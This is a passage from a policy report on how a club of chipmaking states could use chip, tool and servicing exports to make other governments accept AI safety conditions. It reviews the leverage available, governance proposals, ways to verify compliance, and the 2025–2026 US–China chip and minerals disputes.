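| Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Photoresists | Leading supplier | 2–5 years |
| Japan | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Silicon wafers | Leading supplier | Under 5 years |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Most advanced logic chips | About 90% (If Anyone Builds It) | Over 5 years; depends on tools |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Packaging for AI chips | Leading supplier | 2–5 years |
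| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory | Two of three suppliers | 2–5 years |

### How fast each kind of leverage works

A club could withhold finished chips, chipmaking tools, or the servicing and parts that keep installed tools running.

Chips have the shortest useful life, so an outsider's stock becomes obsolete over a few years. Tools last much longer, and each one increases the number of chips a country can make every year. For this reason, the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would presume approval for chip sales to its parties but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. Its drafters worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

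Withholding servicing can work faster than withholding new tools. Lithography, etching and deposition machines need calibration, replacement parts, software updates and visits from engineers after installation, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. ASML typically has to maintain its machines about every six months, and CNAS's sources think that China's immersion DUV fleet would deteriorate sharply within a year without that maintenance. In 2025, €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines it had already installed.

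Nobody has tried a complete cut-off, so the one-year estimate is uncertain. Chinese factories could stockpile spare parts or hire other firms to do the repairs. TrendForce doubts that other firms could fully replace the original makers' precision parts, proprietary software and process settings.

Suppose a country outside the club has a million imported AI chips that last four years, and factories that make 100,000 a year. If the club stops only the sale of chips, and the country keeps buying tools and doubles its output every year, it will have 1.5 million chips after four years, more than it started with. If the club also withholds tools and output stays at 100,000 a year, the country will have 400,000. If losing servicing also halves its output, it will have 200,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a chip embargo by itself can fail against a country with its own factories.

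Servicing also suits conditional access. The club cannot take back a machine it has delivered, but it can stop maintaining it when the buyer breaks the rules and resume when the buyer complies. Stopping service could also hurt the club's members. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that abruptly cutting off ASML's exports or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC, China's two largest memory makers, and raise memory prices for American companies.

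This leverage is mostly unused at present. The United States requires a licence to help China's advanced chip factories, including by servicing their machines, but the Dutch government still allows servicing and repairs in China, according to Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. But Washington has some influence over Dutch servicing. ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in 2024 that the company could service a limited number of restricted machines only without using American content, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. In August 2026, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* cited a Dutch report that the United States was preparing to press for much wider restrictions.

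### Which members could block an outsider

An outsider without chip factories, such as a Gulf state, has to buy finished chips. The United States alone could block most of that supply by refusing licences for chips from Nvidia and the other American designers. The obvious alternative is Huawei, which has few chips to spare. The House Select Committee compares the US estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 with the more than 14 million that American companies expected to deploy in the United States.

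The Netherlands and Japan have much less power over such a buyer. Their companies sell machines to chipmakers like TSMC, which supply both club members and outsiders. To punish the Gulf state, the Dutch government would have to threaten TSMC, a far larger and friendlier target.

China can buy chips or make its own, so a club has to block both. The next table shows which of the five would have to refuse to supply China at each step.

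| What China might seek | Members that would all have to refuse |
|---|---|
| Finished chips from the leading designers | United States |
| A leading foundry to make its own designs | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States |
| EUV machines | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan |
| Deposition and dry etching tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
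| Advanced photoresist coating tools | Japan |

Since a chip has to go through every step, losing one completely would in principle stop a factory. Japan could try to cause this alone by withholding coating tools, or the Netherlands and Japan could try together by withholding immersion DUV machines. In practice, China already owns many of these tools, so refusing to sell it new ones would mainly limit its expansion. China could also concentrate its engineers on developing the one tool it lacked. Using several chokepoints at once would force it to divide its engineers among them.

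The smallest group that could plausibly hold back China's chip supply is the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwanese and South Korean companies would still have to refuse to make Chinese designs or sell HBM to China, but the foreign direct product rule could require this. The House Select Committee believes the rule could also cover all Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, so in principle the United States might manage alone. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Both views can be right, because the rule is much less effective if allied governments will not help enforce it.

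If every government acted only by choice, any absent member would leave a gap.

- Without the United States, Nvidia could sell China its best chips and the club would have little left to offer anyone else.
- Without the Netherlands, China could buy EUV machines and no longer need slower methods.
- Without Japan, it would have Nikon's immersion machines, a large supplier of etching tools and the advanced coating tools.
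- Without Taiwan, TSMC could make Huawei's designs.
- Without South Korea, Huawei could buy the memory it lacks.

Companies in the absent state could also take the sales the others gave up, which economists and trade officials call backfilling. The House Select Committee found that toolmakers outside the United States sold much more to restricted Chinese companies as American rules tightened.

A member that joins late can also leave a lasting gap. The Dutch government agreed in 2023 to align its rules with Washington's, but did not require licences for some older immersion machines until September 2024. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* says that Chinese firms rushed to stockpile those machines in the meantime and have since used them to make more advanced chips. Once the rule changed, the main leverage left over the machines already in China was control of their servicing.

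### Suppliers outside the five

Germany is the most important omission from the five. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines. ASML warns in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that if Zeiss ended the relationship, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. Germany could therefore stop the production of EUV machines, but only for everybody at once, which is a poor way to punish one outsider.

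German cooperation matters more because of what Germany could sell to Chinese toolmakers. The House Select Committee reports that these toolmakers lack optics of Zeiss's quality and have turned to less efficient designs. Zeiss is unlikely to supply them because it has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, but other firms with relevant skills could shorten the time China needs to build its own lithography machines. *The Machine Behind AI*, an online text that names no author, lists Germany's Trumpf as ASML's only laser supplier and puts the Swiss firm VAT's share of the market for chipmaking vacuum valves at 75 per cent. The market share in particular needs a better source, but a component embargo could plausibly leak through either company.

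Other links in the supply chain are easier to leave out. Austria's EV Group made 83 per cent of the tools that bond wafers together, but policymakers have usually considered these tools less strategic than those for lithography or etching. Arm, a Japanese-owned British company, had 43 per cent of the market for core intellectual property, the ready-made blocks that engineers build into new chip designs. But chip designs are easier to transfer than machines, and Chinese companies already have many of them.

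China has its own chokepoint, which it could use to retaliate. It refines almost 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, including nearly all of the heavy ones used in strong magnets. Elcano expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade, even if other countries build alternatives. By the same three tests, this chokepoint is stronger than many in the table.

Other proposals draw the boundary differently. Just Security suggests an export control group of the five plus Germany, beginning with chipmaking tools. An earlier article in The Diplomat proposed a "Semi7" that also included the United Kingdom, with the European Union as an observer. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, a non-binding agreement on chip supply chains, has nine signatories, including Singapore, Israel and Australia, but Taiwan is only a guest. The MATCH Act's category of "allied supplier country" covers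 any friendly state that makes chokepoint equipment or components, so it could include Germany for its optics but exclude Taiwan, whose main strength is making chips.

Five members are more than enough to deny chips to a country that has no chip industry. Against China, there is a strong case for adding Germany, which makes parts that ASML cannot replace and that Chinese toolmakers need. Germany might not have to join if it required export licences for lithography optics and lasers and denied them whenever the club blocked exports of the finished machines. The United Kingdom would probably add more negotiation than leverage, because every member has to agree to each threat.

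## What safety conditions the club could set

The members would also have to agree on what to ask of outsiders. With a condition like "Report every training run of more than 10^26 calculations before it starts", an outsider would know what to do, the members could look for unreported runs, and they could resume chip sales once the reports arrived. "Develop AI responsibly" would be a useless condition, because the members and an outsider could argue for years about whether the outsider had met it.

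The members must also be able to check whether the outsider meets the condition, and they must lift the restriction once it does. No government has yet made chip sales depend on a safety condition of this kind, but researchers have worked out several versions.

### Four proposals

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposes three commitments for members. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with poorer states), and use export controls to keep high-risk AI from non-members. The safety rules would cover only models with dangerous capabilities, and each state would set its own policy for the rest. Sharing benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulating, and export controls would stop non-members from undercutting members.

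Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would write safeguards and check whether states followed them. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that passed, and would reconsider a state that had failed once it came into compliance. Belfield borrows the design from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

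1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique ID, and a registry records who owns it until somebody destroys it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Each seller or owner becomes responsible for the chips in its hands, and auditors make random checks.
3. Members require security features in the chips themselves, such as location checks or limits on the speed of the links between chips.
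4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency.

The safety condition is introduced only in phase 4. The earlier phases make export controls harder to evade, whatever the controls are for, so a government that cared only about holding back China could stop at phase 3. As Belfield argues, the early phases keep the option of a safety agreement open, but they don't commit anyone to one.

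*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Certified countries would license large models, the companies that develop them and the data centres that train them. They would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

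In one version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. Members of a club are usually reluctant to punish an outsider because each would rather leave it to the others. Here, a member that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk its own access to the market, so members would enforce them by default. Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could unravel if a large market left, because others might follow.

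The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the danger of AI systems much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods and chips. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until developers know how to build it safely.

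| Proposal | Who belongs | What a state must do | What it receives | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | The United States and its democratic allies at the core; open to most states that accept the terms | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, help keep high-risk AI from non-members | AI chips and software; for poorer states, aid such as subsidised AI access or cash | An international body, the other members, and powerful members' own intelligence services |
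| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The five; other US allies; probably not China at first | Meet the agency's safeguards and track its chips | Large quantities of the best chips | An International AI Agency |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Any certified country, perhaps starting with a small group | License large models, developers and data centres; perhaps adopt the trade restrictions | Access to members' markets for AI products, and possibly chips | An International AI Organization |
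| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China as founders; eventually every state | Obey the training limits, register clusters above 16 H100s, stop restricted research | Chips, with approval presumed, for use under supervision | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body whose decisions either can veto |

The proposals differ most over China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without it, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of espionage. He also argues that his agreement would be less hostile to China than the present controls, because it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. An agency that began without China could offer this only by later admitting China or by certifying it as a non-member.

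In the MIRI draft, China is a founder with a veto. The United States and China would restrain each other mainly by inspecting each other's data centres, and the threat to withhold chips would be aimed at other countries. The draft is therefore a poor guide to whether the five could use chips to influence China, but it suggests a way to include Taiwan, which China would be unlikely to accept as an equal signatory. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It could accept AI rules and inspections in a similar way.

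Who judges compliance affects r, the chance that a state complies and still gets no chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, because existing controls depend on other factors too. China could therefore pass every audit and still be denied chips, and after several years of denial it would probably expect that outcome. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored training run in writing, so either country could hold up the other's harmless projects. Each could retaliate in kind, which may discourage such delays.

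If a certificate from an independent judge entitled a state to buy chips, this would lower r the most, but a powerful member would like this arrangement least. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. He suggests that the body set standards, that each state write them into its own law, and that inspectors and other members then review the results. Trager and colleagues add that small countries could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, which would make compliance cheaper.

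Military AI is a gap in most of these plans. Trager and colleagues deal only with civilian systems, partly because they expect military arms control to be slower. O'Keefe says his framework probably works best if private companies do most frontier development, since a state may be unwilling to restrain its own laboratories. A country could license every company within its borders and still build a dangerous system in a defence ministry's data centre. The MIRI draft covers military data centres, but with less intrusive checks.

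The members must also choose rewards that they can take back. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept shared chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Selling access to a model that runs in a member's data centre would be safer, because the member could end it in a day. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. As a last resort, their draft would allow sabotage or military strikes against a state trying to build superintelligence.

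### Conditions from easiest to hardest to check

The easiest condition would be security for chips and model weights. A state would have to keep its chips in known buildings, control who enters and stop owners from reselling the chips. Inspectors could check most of this by visiting. Weights are more difficult because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Inspectors can review a company's procedures and hire people to try to break in, but they cannot prove that nobody has taken a copy.

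Requiring states to secure their models against theft would add little burden, since most want to do that anyway. But it would not do much about the main danger, which is that a model's owner handles it carelessly.

A rule that states must register large clusters of chips would be somewhat harder to check. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, and requires an update every 90 days. Members could compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records and then inspect a sample. If a state registered 10,000 chips and 5 per cent were missing, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.5 per cent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 600 for the same chance.

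Sampling cannot find chips that a state never registered. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips, which is near the limit of what other states could detect. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 relies on each government to search its own territory honestly, which a cheating government won't do.

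A state could also promise that its developers will test each model before release, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Outside testers can confirm that the tests took place and, with access to the model, repeat them, but they cannot be sure that the tests would reveal every danger. The developer might also use the model internally for months before releasing it, or somebody might steal it, so Belfield would eventually have regulators assess the risks of a large training run before it begins.

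Countries could adopt the same testing law and enforce it very differently. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, therefore examines both a country's laws and whether they achieve 11 defined results. Trager and colleagues recommend a similar approach, but there is no agreed list of results for AI. A testing condition would still be quite valuable, because meeting it would show that a state was trying.

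Limits on training are the easiest conditions to state and the hardest to check. A maximum number of calculations is the nearest thing in AI to a carbon price, but enforcing it could require members to find very small clusters. One H100 would need about 32 years for 10^24 calculations, and a hundred times as long for 10^26. A state could therefore break a limit of 10^24 within a year by hiding 32 chips, and a limit of 10^26 by hiding 3,200. Nobody could count on finding 32 chips from abroad, though they might find 3,200.

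A limit on training computation becomes harder to enforce as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer would need only 10^24 calculations to train a model that takes 10^26 now. To keep the same models out of reach, the club would have to cut its limit a hundredfold in that time and look for clusters a hundred times smaller. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial feature. It would check researchers' compliance through interviews, embedded auditors and protection for whistleblowers.

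The more an outsider loses by meeting a condition, the more reliable the members' checks must be. Let p be the chance that the members catch a cheat. An outsider that has accepted the chips then keeps its promise if pq(1 − s)v ≥ d − b. Suppose, as before, that v is 100, q is 0.8, and the outsider can replace 30 per cent of its access. It then loses 56 if caught. If registering clusters means a net loss of 5, the outsider will do it honestly even if the members would catch only one cheat in ten. If a limit on training means a net loss of 35, they must catch about 63 per cent. If the net loss is 60, the outsider will cheat even if they catch everyone.

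The training limits that would reduce the risk most therefore need the most reliable checks, but the checks for them are the least reliable. A club would do better to start with security, registration of clusters above several thousand chips, and testing that outsiders can repeat. Registration would also prepare for training limits, because inspectors cannot monitor a data centre they don't know about.

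### What inspectors and chips can confirm now

A licence records what a company sold, to whom and where the buyer promised to put it. It gives the members little evidence about what the buyer did afterwards. Site visits can confirm that the chips are still there, and inspectors can measure a data centre's electricity use and interview its staff.

Nuclear inspectors already do this kind of work on a large scale. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. But Belfield points out that the agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a standard model for inspections. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. Cloud companies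 would have similar worries.

Counting chips is simpler than finding out what they are computing. With the methods of 2025, training a large model needs much faster links between chips than running one does. Inspectors could limit a data centre to slow cables, which would let it run models for users but not train a large one efficiently. Operators could also declare what they ran, and inspectors could repeat some of the work to check that the results matched. Scher and colleagues think such methods can detect the training of a new model more easily than the dangerous use of an existing one.

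On-chip mechanisms could replace some of these visits. In one design, which Belfield calls remote enforcement, the chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. A club could then slow or stop chips it had already delivered, removing one of the main weaknesses of a chip embargo. But buyers would immediately see that the members could also switch off a buyer's data centres in an unrelated dispute. Many states would pay less for such chips or look for other suppliers.

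The technology is not ready for this. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2024 that ideal mechanisms, secure against a state that secretly tried to defeat them, would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might take months. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, so they kept the two-to-five-year estimate. Existing chips would then need replacing or retrofitting. Until then, they conclude, members would need to keep inspectors permanently on site or make sure the chips stayed switched off.

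### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest any government has come to selling chips on conditions. It put most countries in a middle tier. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each company in those countries could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

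Data centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and reported extensively on their operations. American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. Those with trusted status could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI chips in the middle tier, and no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of models trained on the largest clusters. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed states, and could export them only to firms based in the favoured countries, under strict cybersecurity.

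These requirements resemble the easier conditions, security and registration. They were specific enough for a company to know whether it had met them, and BIS could check many of them through licences and reports. But they dealt only with where chips and weights were and who might steal them. The Carnegie Endowment describes no requirement to test models before release or to show that anyone could control them, so a company could have followed every rule and still trained an unsafe system.

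The caps were not safety limits either. In principle, 50,000 H100s in one data centre could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in about 23 days. The rule blocked the largest data centres in much of the world, with a size limit that was to rise each year, but allowed them in the United States and its closest allies. Its designers wanted to keep the most powerful systems in those countries and use chips to bargain with the rest.

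The rule also let governments negotiate a higher cap, but it described no way for a country to move from the middle tier to the favoured one. India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment recommended that the United States say openly that countries could move up, but avoid specifying the necessary reforms, so as to keep its bargaining power. A safety club would need to specify its conditions publicly, because states cannot meet conditions they don't know. Publishing them would also save time. American officials spent months helping to arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and could not have negotiated separately with dozens of governments at once.

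The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Trump administration, under pressure from American companies that wanted to sell more abroad, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A government that had ignored the rule therefore probably did as well as one that had started to negotiate under it. Other governments have reason to remember this when the United States next offers chips on conditions. Trager and colleagues' plan, in which several countries write the restrictions into their own laws, would survive many changes of government, but it would be much less likely to survive one in Washington, since most of the chips that a club would withhold are American designs.

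## Whether outsiders would comply rather than go without

The same threat will move some governments far more than others. China has its own chip industry, military AI work it wants to keep secret, and minerals the five chipmaking states need. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but cannot make advanced chips. An outsider complies if it expects to lose at least as much by refusing as it would, on balance, by complying, and each of these differences affects one of those losses. No government has yet offered chips in return for safer AI, so the evidence comes from chip deals with other purposes and from older bargains over nuclear technology.

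### The H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to sell in China under the American limits. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales. By August Washington had reversed the decision in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then called Nvidia in over suspected security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

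The much faster H200 followed a similar course over a longer period. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to let Nvidia sell it to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It also capped sales to China and Macau at half the quantity American customers bought, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. By then Chinese officials had reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

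Beijing seemed to relent in March, when PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described new import approvals, but two months later the chips had not arrived. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies pulled back on guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, went ahead in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

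The arrangement broke down in November. On 16 November BIS issued its rule on remote access to American chips, giving overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of that generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. Nvidia did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

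### What access is worth to China

At full speed, 600,000 H200 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about two days. A government that refuses to let them in seems unlikely to admit inspectors in order to get more.

However, Chinese developers may have had better chips elsewhere. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. This is a strong claim from a small outlet, but if it is even half right, China lost fairly little by turning down the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in the article, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

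Beijing's refusal may therefore reflect a high s, the share of access that China can replace, more than a low v, the value of access. US export approvals are further evidence that v is large. The US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. That is more than four times its highest estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2025, and Nvidia and AMD would be unlikely to have applied for so many licences without customers in mind.

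The remote access rule should be a better test, because it targets the rented chips. Strict enforcement could cut off a major source of the computing China needs for its best models, according to Business Standard's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026). If Beijing still kept the H200 out after its companies lost their computing abroad, a chip club would have little to threaten it with. If Beijing let the H200 in, the club would have more leverage than the events of 2026 suggest.

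Beijing also worried about security. The US government could legally collect its 25 per cent only if the chips passed through American territory, and Engadget reports that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities. A club that required chips to report their location, or to stop working without a renewed certificate, would be asking China to buy chips with the kind of built-in weakness it already suspects in Nvidia's.

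### What a safety condition would cost

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering chatbots to the public, although the assessment deals largely with political content. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities would not be a big step. China also has its own reasons to want safer AI, so b, its benefit from complying, is above zero. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that China joined the United States and others at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in acknowledging the risks of misuse and of misaligned systems.

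The hardest part of complying is letting foreigners check. An inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might also find out whether the armed forces used it. An accurate register of large clusters would include any smuggled Nvidia chips, and American investigators could use it to trace the sellers. The club's members could promise an amnesty for chips that China declared, though the US Congress seems unlikely to agree to one at present.

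Who sets the rule also matters. China's Foreign Ministry described the remote access rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. It would probably describe any condition set by the United States and four of its partners in the same way, and giving in would embarrass China even if the condition was mild. Accepting an identical rule from a body that China had helped to found would be less embarrassing.

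### Whether Beijing would believe the threat and the promise

The compliance condition, (q − r)(1 − s)v ≥ d − b, depends on credibility through q, the chance that an outsider is cut off after refusing, and r, the chance that it is cut off after complying.

American threats are serious enough in the short run. The H20 licence requirement left Nvidia with unsold stock and a $4.5 billion charge. But Washington dropped the requirement within four months, and it allowed the H200, a far better chip, after about two years. China had not changed how it develops AI in the meantime. It had restricted mineral exports, which helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get chips by holding out and retaliating, and a safety club would inherit Washington's reputation for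 backing down.

The record on promised chips is more complicated. For most of 2026 Washington kept its side of the H200 deal, while Beijing kept most of the chips out. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But the rule of 16 November came three months after ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s on terms that kept most of their allowance outside China, where the rule applies. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

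The causes of the November reversal matter more for r than the reversal itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman. She once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Huang returned on 23 November after Trump intervened. On the same day Washington put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*). On 3 December senators of both parties questioned Huang about smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

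Earlier, Trump had suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The same article describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China. China's access to chips thus depended on a scandal, a summit and opinion in Congress, and Beijing could not have changed any of these by testing its models more carefully.

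Iran had a worse experience with this type of bargain. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it limited its nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, objecting among other things that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's role in regional conflicts. Inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and it kept complying at first, but reduced its compliance as the sanctions grew. Any government that signs an inspection agreement with Washington now has to consider that a later president might add new demands.

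To illustrate how much this weakens a club, suppose v is 100 and Beijing thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of being cut off if it refuses and a 50 per cent chance if it complies. If it can replace half of its access, complying is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. China would then register its clusters at a net loss of 5 but reject a training limit at a net loss of 35. If the members convinced it that r, the chance of being cut off despite complying, was only 10 per cent, complying would be worth 30, which is still too little for it to accept the training limit. The members would also have to close enough loopholes that China could replace only 40 per cent of its access, which would raise the value of complying to 36.

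The members could lower r by splitting the exchange into small steps, for example 50,000 chips for each quarter's verified reports. Neither side would then risk more than one quarter's chips or reports. They could also promise to continue goods and services that China still receives. Dutch engineers service ASML's machines in Chinese factories today, so a promise to continue would be easier to believe than a promise to start selling something Washington has forbidden for years.

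### China's control over minerals

China has export controls on rare earths and other minerals that it can tighten, suspend or renew. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describe which controls are in force.

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
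|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, on processing technology, and on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

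China introduced the first two after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, and the third during the tariff dispute of 2025. The fourth resembles the American foreign direct product rule because it would extend Chinese law to goods made abroad. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony.

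Mineral controls work faster than most chip controls. Factories use up magnets every day, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run short of them. A ban on selling chipmaking tools to China takes years to show its full effect. In a confrontation over a safety condition, China's retaliation would therefore probably hurt the members before their embargo had much effect.

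Beijing uses these controls much as a club would use chips. Supplies continue while the truce with Washington holds, but the latest extensions last only two months, so the threat of a cutoff remains. The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Beijing could retaliate simply by letting a suspension of the controls lapse.

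But the minerals have not given China control over American policy. Beijing extended the rare earth suspension on 9 November, and Washington issued the remote access rule a week later. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium ban too. Perhaps neither side wanted to spoil the talks between Trump and Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes action on technology just before he meets Xi, so Beijing may also have seen the rule as something to bargain over.

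China can also treat members differently and target the one that depends on it most. The suspension announced on 24 November covers only exports to the United States, and BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*, a minor source, says it is unclear whether Japan will get similar relief on rare earths. A threat by the club against China, by contrast, works only if several members carry it out together.

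### States with money but no chip industry

A Gulf state has much less room to refuse, because it has to buy its chips and holds nothing like China's power over magnets.

The United Arab Emirates has already accepted demanding terms. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, stop the diversion of chips, and invest in American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

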